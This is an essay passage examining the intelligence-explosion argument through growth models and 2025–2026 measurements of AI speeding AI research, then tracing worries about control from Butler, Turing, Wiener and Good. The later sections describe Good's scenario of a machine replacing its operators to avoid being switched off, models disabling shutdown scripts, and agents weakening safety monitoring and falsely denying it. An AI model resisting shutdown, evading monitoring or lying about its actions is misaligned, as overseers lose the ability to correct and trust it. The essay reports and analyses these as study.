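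Writers also often trace the explosion to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with von Neumann about "some essential singularity in the history of the race". They had been discussing the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life. Ulam's account does not mention machines designing other machines, so it belongs to a different line of thought. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* likewise calls Good's prediction more specific.

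Treating the claims as one makes them harder to judge. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) credits Good with predicting intelligence "far beyond the human level in all respects", but those words do not appear on the page it cites. It also rejects the intelligence explosion because nobody has observed one. The lack of a sudden leap so far is evidence about how fast machines improve, but it does not settle whether they will exceed people or whether they can help to design their successors.

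## Whether the intelligence explosion argument holds

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo every person intellectually. His few lines leave several steps for the reader to fill in. Written out in full, the argument needs at least these:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be a better designer than any person.
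3. It will therefore be able to design a machine better than itself.
4. Every later machine will also be able to design its own superior.
5. The gains will stay large and will come quickly.

Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from the premise that machines "could design even better machines." He gave no reason in that passage why the gains should stay large or come quickly, as an explosion requires.

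A machine cleverer than any person might also be unable to design its own superior. Good compared the machine with "any man however clever", but thousands of engineers will have designed it, using methods that others spent decades developing. The machine might outdo each of them separately and still be unable to do what they did together. Turing had similarly described the search for new techniques, in 1948, as the work of the whole human community. The usual answer is that people can run many copies of the machine at once. This is a good answer, but it makes the explosion depend on how many computers are available.

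### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), rebuilt Good's argument so that readers could examine each premise separately. He distinguished three levels of machine:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an ordinary person.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- **AI++** is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

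David Chalmers argued that there will be human-level AI, that it will lead to AI above human level (AI+), and that AI+ will lead to AI far above human level (AI++). He made each claim on the condition that nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so his claims could be true even if the process were far slower than the one Good had in mind.

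Chalmers expected AI because the brain is a machine that people could in principle copy, and because evolution, a mindless process, produced human intelligence. The step to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can easily adjust the method to produce something cleverer, so Chalmers required a method that people can extend. Training has been such a method so far, since developers have repeatedly improved models with more computing power and better techniques.

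For the step from AI+ to AI++, he made explicit an assumption that Good had left unstated, and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than the people who built it, for example, it can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If this continues, the fiftieth machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

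Chalmers thought denying this assumption might be the most promising way to resist the argument. Two years later he expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper in a journal's special issue had concentrated on the assumption.

### Adding time to the argument

The proportionality thesis concerns the size of each step but not how long it takes. A simple growth model covers both. Let R be all the research on AI done so far, and let the machines' ability be R<sup>r</sup>, where r measures how well research pays. If machines do all the research, on a fixed number of computers, then research accumulates at a rate equal to their ability:

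dR/dt = R<sup>r</sup>

To double R, the machines must do as much research as has already been done, and they work at a speed of about R<sup>r</sup>. This takes time proportional to R divided by R<sup>r</sup>, which is R<sup>1−r</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Years for each doubling of R | Time for ten doublings | Growth in ability by then |
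|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | just under 2 years | about 1,000,000 times |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, … | 10 years | about 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, … | about 75 years | 32 times |

Machines improve machines in all three cases, but ability explodes only when r is greater than 1. With r = 2, the model gives infinite ability after two years, which is impossible, so something outside the model must stop the process before then. With r = 1, ability grows at a steady percentage rate, like money at compound interest. With r = 0.5, ability rises by the same amount every year, so the percentage growth keeps shrinking, as it does for any r below 1.

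In this model, how fast ability grows is also separate from whether its growth accelerates. If r were 1 and ability doubled every month, people living through it might well call it an explosion, even though the doubling time stayed the same. With r at 2, the doublings would come faster over time, but if the first took a century, nobody alive at the start would notice much change.

Chalmers credits an early argument of this kind to Ray Solomonoff, an American who took part in the Dartmouth summer of 1956 and published *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals, say every two years. If machines as intelligent as people took over the design work, the next doubling would take two years. Running twice as fast after each doubling, they would finish the second in one year and the third in six months, and an unlimited number of doublings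 would fit into four years.

This assumes that every doubling of ability takes the same amount of research. Ability would then grow exponentially with accumulated research, which is more optimistic than any value of r in the growth model.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

François Chollet, a French software engineer who designed a well-known test of machine reasoning, objects to treating intelligence as something a machine can simply have more of. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that every intelligence is specialised for the problems its surroundings pose, and that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He wrote that no individual has ever designed something more intelligent than a person, so a machine with a somewhat better brain than ours would have no special power to do so. He accepted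 that civilisation improves itself, but only gradually.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad says that any such hypothesis must name a quantity, say that its growth will accelerate, and say that this will lead to a break in human history. Thorstad focuses on the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents that improve themselves.

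Chalmers partly answered this objection. The argument works for any ability that helps to increase itself, whether or not it is called intelligence, and extends to other abilities only if they rise with it. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate. A machine that improved very fast at AI research but remained mediocre at other things would fit the growth model but not Good's definition. Chollet's objection therefore weakens Good's conclusion more than it weakens the feedback loop. His remark about civilisation is also somewhat weaker, because language models learn from what civilisation has written down and can use many of its tools.

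Measuring progress is a harder problem. Each doubling of a chess program's computing time adds roughly the same number of rating points. If the program's efficiency doubles every year, its progress therefore looks exponential when measured in computing time but closer to linear when measured in rating points. For this argument, an estimate of r means little unless it is based on how much useful research a machine does in a day.

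### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad mainly objects that advocates of the explosion have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that researchers find the easy ideas first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), finding that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

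This challenges the assumption that the gains stay large but does not refute it, because the model already allows for growing difficulty. The argument depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than researchers improve. When a field has advanced at a steady pace, r is roughly the number of times its output doubled for each doubling of research effort. In the period Bloom's group studied, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5 even though ideas became much harder to find. For the whole American economy, the same group's figures give an r of only 0.32.

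Software is closer to AI research than either of these. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes an attempt by this research group to measure r for several kinds of program. It uses a standard equation from the economics of growth, in which A is the efficiency of the software and E is the research effort:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θA<sup>−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

The left side is the percentage rate of improvement, and θ sets its overall pace. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, since teams working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. If the software does all the research on a fixed number of computers, E is proportional to A, and the rate of improvement varies as A<sup>λ−β</sup>. This rate rises as the software improves only if λ is greater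 than β. The ratio λ/β is r, so the threshold is again 1.

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change and publish the results. Epoch AI converted the gains in playing strength into equivalent computing time and used the number of tests as its measure of effort. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value slightly above 1 is quite possible. Its middle estimates were above 1 for software in computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. But each of these estimates rests on a single average growth rate and a count of the people who published in the field, so Epoch AI is right to give more weight to the chess result.

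Forethought, a British research organisation, defended the possibility of an explosion in a series of papers in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r for AI software is more likely than not to be above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden then modelled what would follow, using a central estimate of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and letting r fall as software approaches its limits. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

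The growth model shows how much these differences matter.

| Estimate | r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.32 | 1.6 times |
| AI software, Forethought's low end | 0.4 | 1.5 times |
| Chess software | 0.83 | 1.13 times |
| AI software, Forethought's central figure | 1.2 | 0.87 times |
| AI software, Forethought's high end | 3.6 | 0.16 times |
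| Transistors on a chip | about 5 | 0.06 times |

At 1.2 the acceleration is gentle, and the time per doubling halves after five doublings. Forethought's range runs from a process that fizzles out to one that would be over almost as soon as people noticed it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain. It attributes the uncertainty to weak data and badly specified models, and argues for targeted experiments instead of more estimates from historical data.

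### Computers, experiments and very large brains

The growth model assumes that research consists only of thinking, but AI researchers also have to train models to find out whether an idea works, which takes computers and time. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for thinking and programming and five for waiting while experiments run. Machines that think a hundred times faster would cut it to just over five weeks, and even faster thinking could not cut it below five.

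Epoch AI considers this a reason for caution about its own estimates. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster computers let researchers try more complicated ideas. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who helped produce the estimates, has since argued that an explosion from software alone is unlikely. He sees researchers and computing power as complements, like cooks and ovens. Both grew quickly over the period the data cover, so the data cannot show what would happen if the number of researchers multiplied while computing power stayed the same.

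Davidson's reply is that better researchers need not run the same experiments. They can choose more promising ones, test ideas on smaller models and stop failures early. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a formula such as

pace = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½C<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments, and both are 1 today. If ρ is −1, the formula reproduces the ten-week project, and unlimited labour only doubles the pace. If ρ is −0.4, the limit is nearly 6 times today's pace, and if ρ is −0.2, it is 32 times. As ρ approaches 0 the limit disappears, and the pace becomes the square root of L × C. Much of the disagreement between Erdil and Davidson is therefore about a number that nobody has measured well for AI research.

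A limit on software progress might not prevent an explosion, because machines might also improve hardware. Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought distinguished three kinds of feedback, one through software alone, one that also includes chip design, and one that includes factories as well. Epoch AI agrees that growth in software and hardware together could accelerate under much weaker conditions than growth in software alone. But factories take years to build, so growth that depends on them would probably be slower at first than the process Good imagined.

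Size might be another limit. Good had worried in 1962 that a brain with too many neurons could become unmanageable. He thought this might explain why genius is said to be close to madness and why people are not much more intelligent than they are.

However, he preferred other explanations. He thought that geniuses and mad people had often been ill-treated in childhood. He also thought that smaller neurons might have too much noise in their signals, larger heads might make people top-heavy, and bones might not support taller bodies. These physical limits don't apply to machines, so the modest size of human brains is poor evidence that larger artificial ones would fail. Developers have since built far larger neural networks without finding a size beyond which they become unmanageable, though a large group of cooperating machines could still have trouble organising its work.

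### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly chose whether to allow them to use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

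In METR's next experiment, by contrast, programmers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI, according to an August 2026 report by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR thought even this was too low. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that more and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once.

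The laboratories' own figures are much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated the speed-up as fourfold on average.

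There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. In 2025, some programmers thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed.

These experiments, code counts and surveys concern how fast people work with current tools. None of them shows whether one improvement in AI makes the next come sooner, so they do not bear on r.

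METR then examined Anthropic's output, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use over eleven weeks from August to October 2026. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The statistical uncertainty range is 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

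METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

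Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that released models alone could suggest a single jump, with Mythos, and the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that reading out. The result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

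### What a doubled pace implies

If AI has roughly doubled a laboratory's rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

1. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If each normally contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If software normally contributes two thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast.
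2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally and can replace each other fairly easily, as in the formula above when ρ is close to 0. Labour must then rise by the square of the increase in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes that increase to be two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

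Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at about twelve times. Their agreement with Cotra's figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because self-reports of this kind have been badly wrong before and her figure depends heavily on the square. Cotra says the true number could be substantially higher or lower. She compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many employees would achieve less, because people in large teams get in each other's way.

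In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project estimate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up to 1.7 times the historical pace. The figure is their interpretation of METR's estimate, not a new measurement. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even with the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 per cent.

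They concluded that an intelligence explosion is likely soon. But several of their forecasting methods extend recent trends in a straight line or at a constant rate, without accounting for AI's effect on AI research. These methods can help estimate when machines will match the best researchers, but not whether progress will accelerate afterwards.

### Whether the evidence bears on r

Progress can speed up for a time even if r is below 1, as machines take over a growing share of the work. A laboratory that replaced a thousand researchers with the equivalent of a million would move much faster at first, whatever the value of r. Later, r would determine whether the pace kept rising or began to fall. METR's finding is therefore mainly evidence about present speed, and the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derive from it is not an estimate of r.

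Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, nevertheless finds some indirect evidence about r by dividing the feedback loop into its links.

- **From better models to more research labour.** Research labour at Anthropic seems to have grown a great deal while test scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Davidson had expected much less extra labour from that rise, so he now thinks this link is much stronger than he did.
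- **From more labour to more effective research.** The doubled pace counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It does not count against a limit of several times today's pace. Davidson has changed his mind only slightly here.
- **From more research to better models.** Causes other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. If the same effort was producing more than before, this link is a little stronger too.

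The acceleration is evidence for a strong feedback loop even if AI did not cause it. If progress sped up without much help from AI, and without much faster hiring or growth in computing power for experiments, then each unit of research must have produced more progress than people thought, which also points to a higher r. Rejecting both conclusions requires disputing the doubling itself, which is possible while the analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9.

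METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it was not confident, and Anthropic removed its analysis of several particular bottlenecks. A year is also too short to test Erdil's view. Anthropic's computing power kept growing during METR's measurements, whereas the argument for a software explosion is about what happens when computing power stays fixed. Nobody has yet observed a laboratory in which machines do all the research.

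Davidson concludes that the evidence makes accelerating progress more likely but that it "could still go either way". This is a fair reading. Good's argument has held up better than its critics expected, although his "unquestionably" was too strong. Machines now help to design better machines, enough to show in one laboratory's results. Whether that becomes an explosion depends on r, which is slightly below 1 in the best software data and slightly above 1 in Forethought's estimate.

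## Who would be in control

Whether fast or slow, progress towards machines more capable than people raises the question of who would decide what they do. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, asked it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he signed "Cellarius". The Christchurch newspaper *The Press* published it on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared.

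### Butler's horses and dogs

Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. The clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century had evolved into the watch, and usefulness to people had taken the place of natural selection. Machines were improving much faster than animals ever had, and people were giving them more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler thought would do for machines what intellect had done for people. Eventually, he thought, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

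Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. This protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and he pointed out that machines already helped to make machines. He ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He argued that if people could no longer live without machines, this proved their servitude had already begun.

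Depending on machines does not by itself mean being ruled by them. People cannot live without wheat, and nobody concludes that wheat rules them. But Butler had described how people could lose control even if the machines wanted nothing. People hand over one task after another because each handover is worthwhile, until they cannot take the tasks back.

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) follows the idea through Butler's later work. In 1865 he took a more hopeful view of machines as extensions of the human body. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) returns to the danger in three chapters called "The Book of the Machines", a treatise that has persuaded an imaginary country to destroy its advanced machinery. The treatise rejects the objection that machines cannot breed, arguing that they can use people to reproduce as flowers use bees. It also argues that machines progress by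 exploiting "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests", since a better machine is always profitable.

Turing listed "The Book of the Machines" among the references of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon*, and she thought it might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine.

### Turing's two forecasts

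Turing spoke about control in two radio talks. The BBC's Third Programme broadcast the first, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May 1951. If a machine can think, he said, it might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" People might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but as a species they would still "feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which he said troubles nobody because it would take millions of years. He called the danger from machines "much closer" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

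In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

Turing did not explain how his two forecasts fit together, although a machine that people can switch off at will has hardly taken control. His reference to Butler suggests one answer. In *Erewhon* machines gain power because people come to depend on them, so people might be able to switch a machine off but depend on it too much to do so.

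Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant these remarks. Copeland called them "comic-strip stuff". Proudfoot saw "gentle mockery" of people who fear runaway machines, though with a serious edge. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, argues that the mockery had a particular target, intellectuals in powerful positions, and traces it through several years:

- **November 1946**: Sir Charles Darwin, Turing's director at the National Physical Laboratory, told readers of *The Times* that the new machines would imitate only the brain's unconscious, automatic part.
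- **February 1947**: Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into "masters", who plan its programs, and "servants", who feed it cards. He expected the machine to take over both jobs. The masters might resist by hiding their work behind "well chosen gibberish", which he called "a very real danger".
- **1948**: Turing wrote that people are unwilling to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals, and that intellectuals "have more to lose".
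- **1951**: In *A Heretical Theory*, he predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand the machines.

Writers on the risks of AI usually take Turing literally. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the second talk under "machine takeover" and ends its quotation just before the reference to *Erewhon*, Turing's only hint about how machines would take control. Wilks (2019), though sceptical about superintelligence, calls the first talk a "warning" in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* His quotation joins two separate sentences without marking the gap, omitting Turing's references to pigs and rats and his statement that the danger was "remote but not astronomically remote".

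Gonçalves makes a good case about whom Turing was teasing in the second talk. His reading fits the first talk less well, since that talk is about people "as a species". In it, Turing also said he could not offer the usual comfort that some human characteristic would always be beyond machines. Turing could joke about who would object to his forecast and still believe it, and Gonçalves himself thinks Turing believed in the machines he described.

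Gonçalves also suggests that Turing hoped machines taught by individuals, rather than by states or large companies, would spread power more evenly. The evidence is thin, and part of it is a joke that proud owners would one day repeat the funny things their machines had said that morning. Those who read Turing literally are right on the main point, because he did expect machines to surpass people and probably to rule them. But he offered no safeguard except the power switch, and he did not suggest that anyone should stop building them.

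### Giving the machine an aim

Good was more interested in what to do about it. In his IBM lecture of December 1958, he said that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he said, would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

A year later the American mathematician Norbert Wiener explained why that might be difficult. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that learning machines, such as the draughts programs that beat their own authors, could go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He was responding to the popular belief, much like Lovelace's, that machines originate nothing.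 Many people inferred from this belief that machines must always remain under human control, and dismissed Butler's prediction.

Wiener saw two dangers, which make each other worse. The first is speed, because people can correct a machine only if they notice a problem in time, and a fast machine may finish before they do. The second is that a machine takes its instructions literally. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. If the factory makes 1,000 bottles a day more than it can sell, he has about 180,000 unsold bottles by then. If a faster factory builds up this surplus a hundred times as quickly and he takes just as long to notice, he has 18 million.

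Wiener also used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He warned that a machine that had learned to fight from war games might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country really wanted. He concluded that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

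"Serving human beings" is a purpose that can go wrong in this way. Jack Williamson had shown how in his story *With Folded Hands* (1947), which *AI Risk & Opportunity* includes in its timeline. Williamson's machines must serve and obey people and guard them from harm, so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

Wiener's danger is also more immediate than Good's, because it requires only a fast machine that does exactly what its owner asked, not one cleverer than people. He thought cleverer machines posed a further problem, which he compared to slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He thought clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their duller Roman masters.

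### One oracle for the world

In his 1962 essay, Good discussed who should own the machines. He expected them to eliminate disease, which would cause overpopulation, and to design efficient robots, which would cause unemployment. To compensate, they would need to make useful political and economic suggestions, which they could do if "properly 'motivated'". He thought that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

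Good was not worried that America and Russia might build the first two machines. He thought the machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to merge. He wrote "Oracles of the world unite!" and called the merger a possible route to world government.

The plan behind the joke has a gap. If the merger is the machines' decision and not the United Nations', Good does not say how the United Nations would gain control of the result. A single machine would also have no rival to check it. Cade, writing in 1966 and quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, was more pessimistic about competition. Cade argued that a government would get worse advice if it limited what its machine knew, but would in effect hand the country over to the machine if it didn't. Cade expected some country to accept that loss of control, and the others to have to follow or be dominated.

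### "Docile enough"

Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought such a machine would be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he admitted that "the sign is uncertain", so the value might be negative. The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

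Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it looks circular. People need the machine's advice because they do not know how to control it, but they can trust that advice only if the machine already works in their interest.

Good's weight of evidence shows how serious the problem is. Suppose a docile machine would offer a convincing method of control nine times out of ten. A machine that wanted to escape control, and was clever enough to hide it, would offer one just as often. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of that ratio, is 0. A convincing answer therefore gives no evidence that the machine is docile.

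People can break the circle if they can test the method without relying on the machine. If methods from docile machines pass the test 90 per cent of the time and methods from deceptive ones pass 9 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the machine is docile by 10. Testing a method is often easier than inventing it, just as checking a mathematical proof is often easier than finding one. But unlike a valid proof, a method of control that works now may fail later, when the machine is more powerful and it is too late to correct the mistake.

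People could also ask the machine while it is still too weak to deceive them, and use its advice to control a slightly stronger one. Good's condition might therefore be met, but people would need some control before they ask, and Good does not say how they would get it.

### Why the switch might not help

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, dealt with the safeguard that Turing had mentioned. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes the passage. Good wrote that some people proposed to be ready to switch off the machine's power, but that "it is not as simple as that". The machine could proceed in steps:

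1. It recommends who should be appointed to operate it, and that they should be well paid. It chooses older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs.
2. It replaces the operators with robots, so that nobody can switch it off.
3. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks".
4. If necessary, it has them imprisoned or executed.

Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

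The argument is strong because the machine can only give advice at first. A sensible employer might accept its first recommendation, and the switch still works at that stage. As in Butler's account, people give up control themselves. But they could refuse at the first or second step, and the story depends on their failing to see where it leads.

It also assumes that the machine wants to stay on, but Good does not explain why in the passage. Later writers argued that a machine cannot achieve its aim while switched off, so almost any aim gives it some reason to resist shutdown. On this view, Wiener's bottle factory, which follows its instructions literally, has a reason to protect its power supply.

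Good thought the chance of an ultraintelligent machine was worth discussing early because the consequences would be enormous, "good or bad". He called for an association to study the dangers and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. The same paper mentions a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation.

He also considered what would be lost if machines replaced people altogether. If machines cannot be conscious, a world of machines would be "a zombie world", complex but pointless, with nobody to be interested in it. He gave such a world a value of zero, and gave a negative value to many human societies, in which a few had lived in luxury and most in misery.

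In 1958 Good had wanted people to give the machine its aim. By 1982 he wrote that philosophers had not come near to solving their problems in 2,500 years, and that one could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them, ethics included. This makes the circularity of his 1965 argument worse, because people can at least try to test a method of control, but they have no agreed test for a correct theory of ethics. Wilks called a similar suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom "a very odd conclusion". Bostrom had argued at length that a superintelligence's values need have no connection with human ones, so it is strange to propose deferring to them.

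### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good seems to have become much more pessimistic in old age. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, quotes a short biography that Good wrote about himself in the third person for a Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. In it, Good recalls his 1965 sentence about the survival of man and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were "lemmings".

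The evidence for this is a single unpublished biography, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony and which one author, Barrat, quotes. He got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years, who had already told him that Good had changed his mind. She was well placed to know, but she also supplied the document, so her memory is not fully independent support. Barrat's book argues that superintelligence is dangerous, and he makes mistakes elsewhere, such as placing Good in "Hut 18" at Bletchley Park. Such mistakes give little reason to doubt a direct quotation, though, and the passage repeats a phrase from the 1965 paper about man building the machine "in his own image". The passage is probably genuine, but it should be cited as what Good suspected at 82, and on Barrat's authority.

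Barrat exaggerates when he calls Good's change of view a U-turn. Good had mentioned extermination in his first lecture on the subject, and in 1970 he had described how machines might take over. His view of competition changed more. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle their countries' rivalry by merging, but by 1998 that kind of rivalry made him despair.

### Shutdown, oversight and the disputes of 2026

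Experiments have begun to test whether machines resist being switched off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported that several models given simple tasks sometimes disabled a script about to shut down their computer. Some did so even when told to allow the shutdown. In October 2026, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

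So far this looks more like Wiener's danger than Good's. A model can remove an obstacle to finishing its task without any wish for power, and none of these models came close to choosing its own operators. But METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report makes that little comfort. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing the wrong aims was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or how Anthropic had trained them.

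Some of the people building these systems want governments to deal with the competition that made Good despair. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In November the leaders of those companies argued in public about whether people should ever willingly hand over control. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd"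 to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will (Newsweek, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026), but Axios stood by its story.

Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear for driving but less clear for recommending staff, the first job of the machine in Good's 1970 story.

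## Forecasts of when, and at what cost

Good hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards by 1980. In the same 1970 paper he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so it might have arrived in 1984, only four years after his date for that discussion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced this and other early forecasts to their original publications for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. The table lists these forecasts with Turing's two forecasts, a poll that Donald Michie published in 1973, and forecasts from late 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Sentinel and Ege Erdil.

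| Forecaster and date | Event | Expected | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes, an average questioner has at most a 70% chance of telling machine from person | about 2000 | none |
| Turing, 1952 | A machine stands a chance in the game "with no questions barred" | 2052 or later | none |
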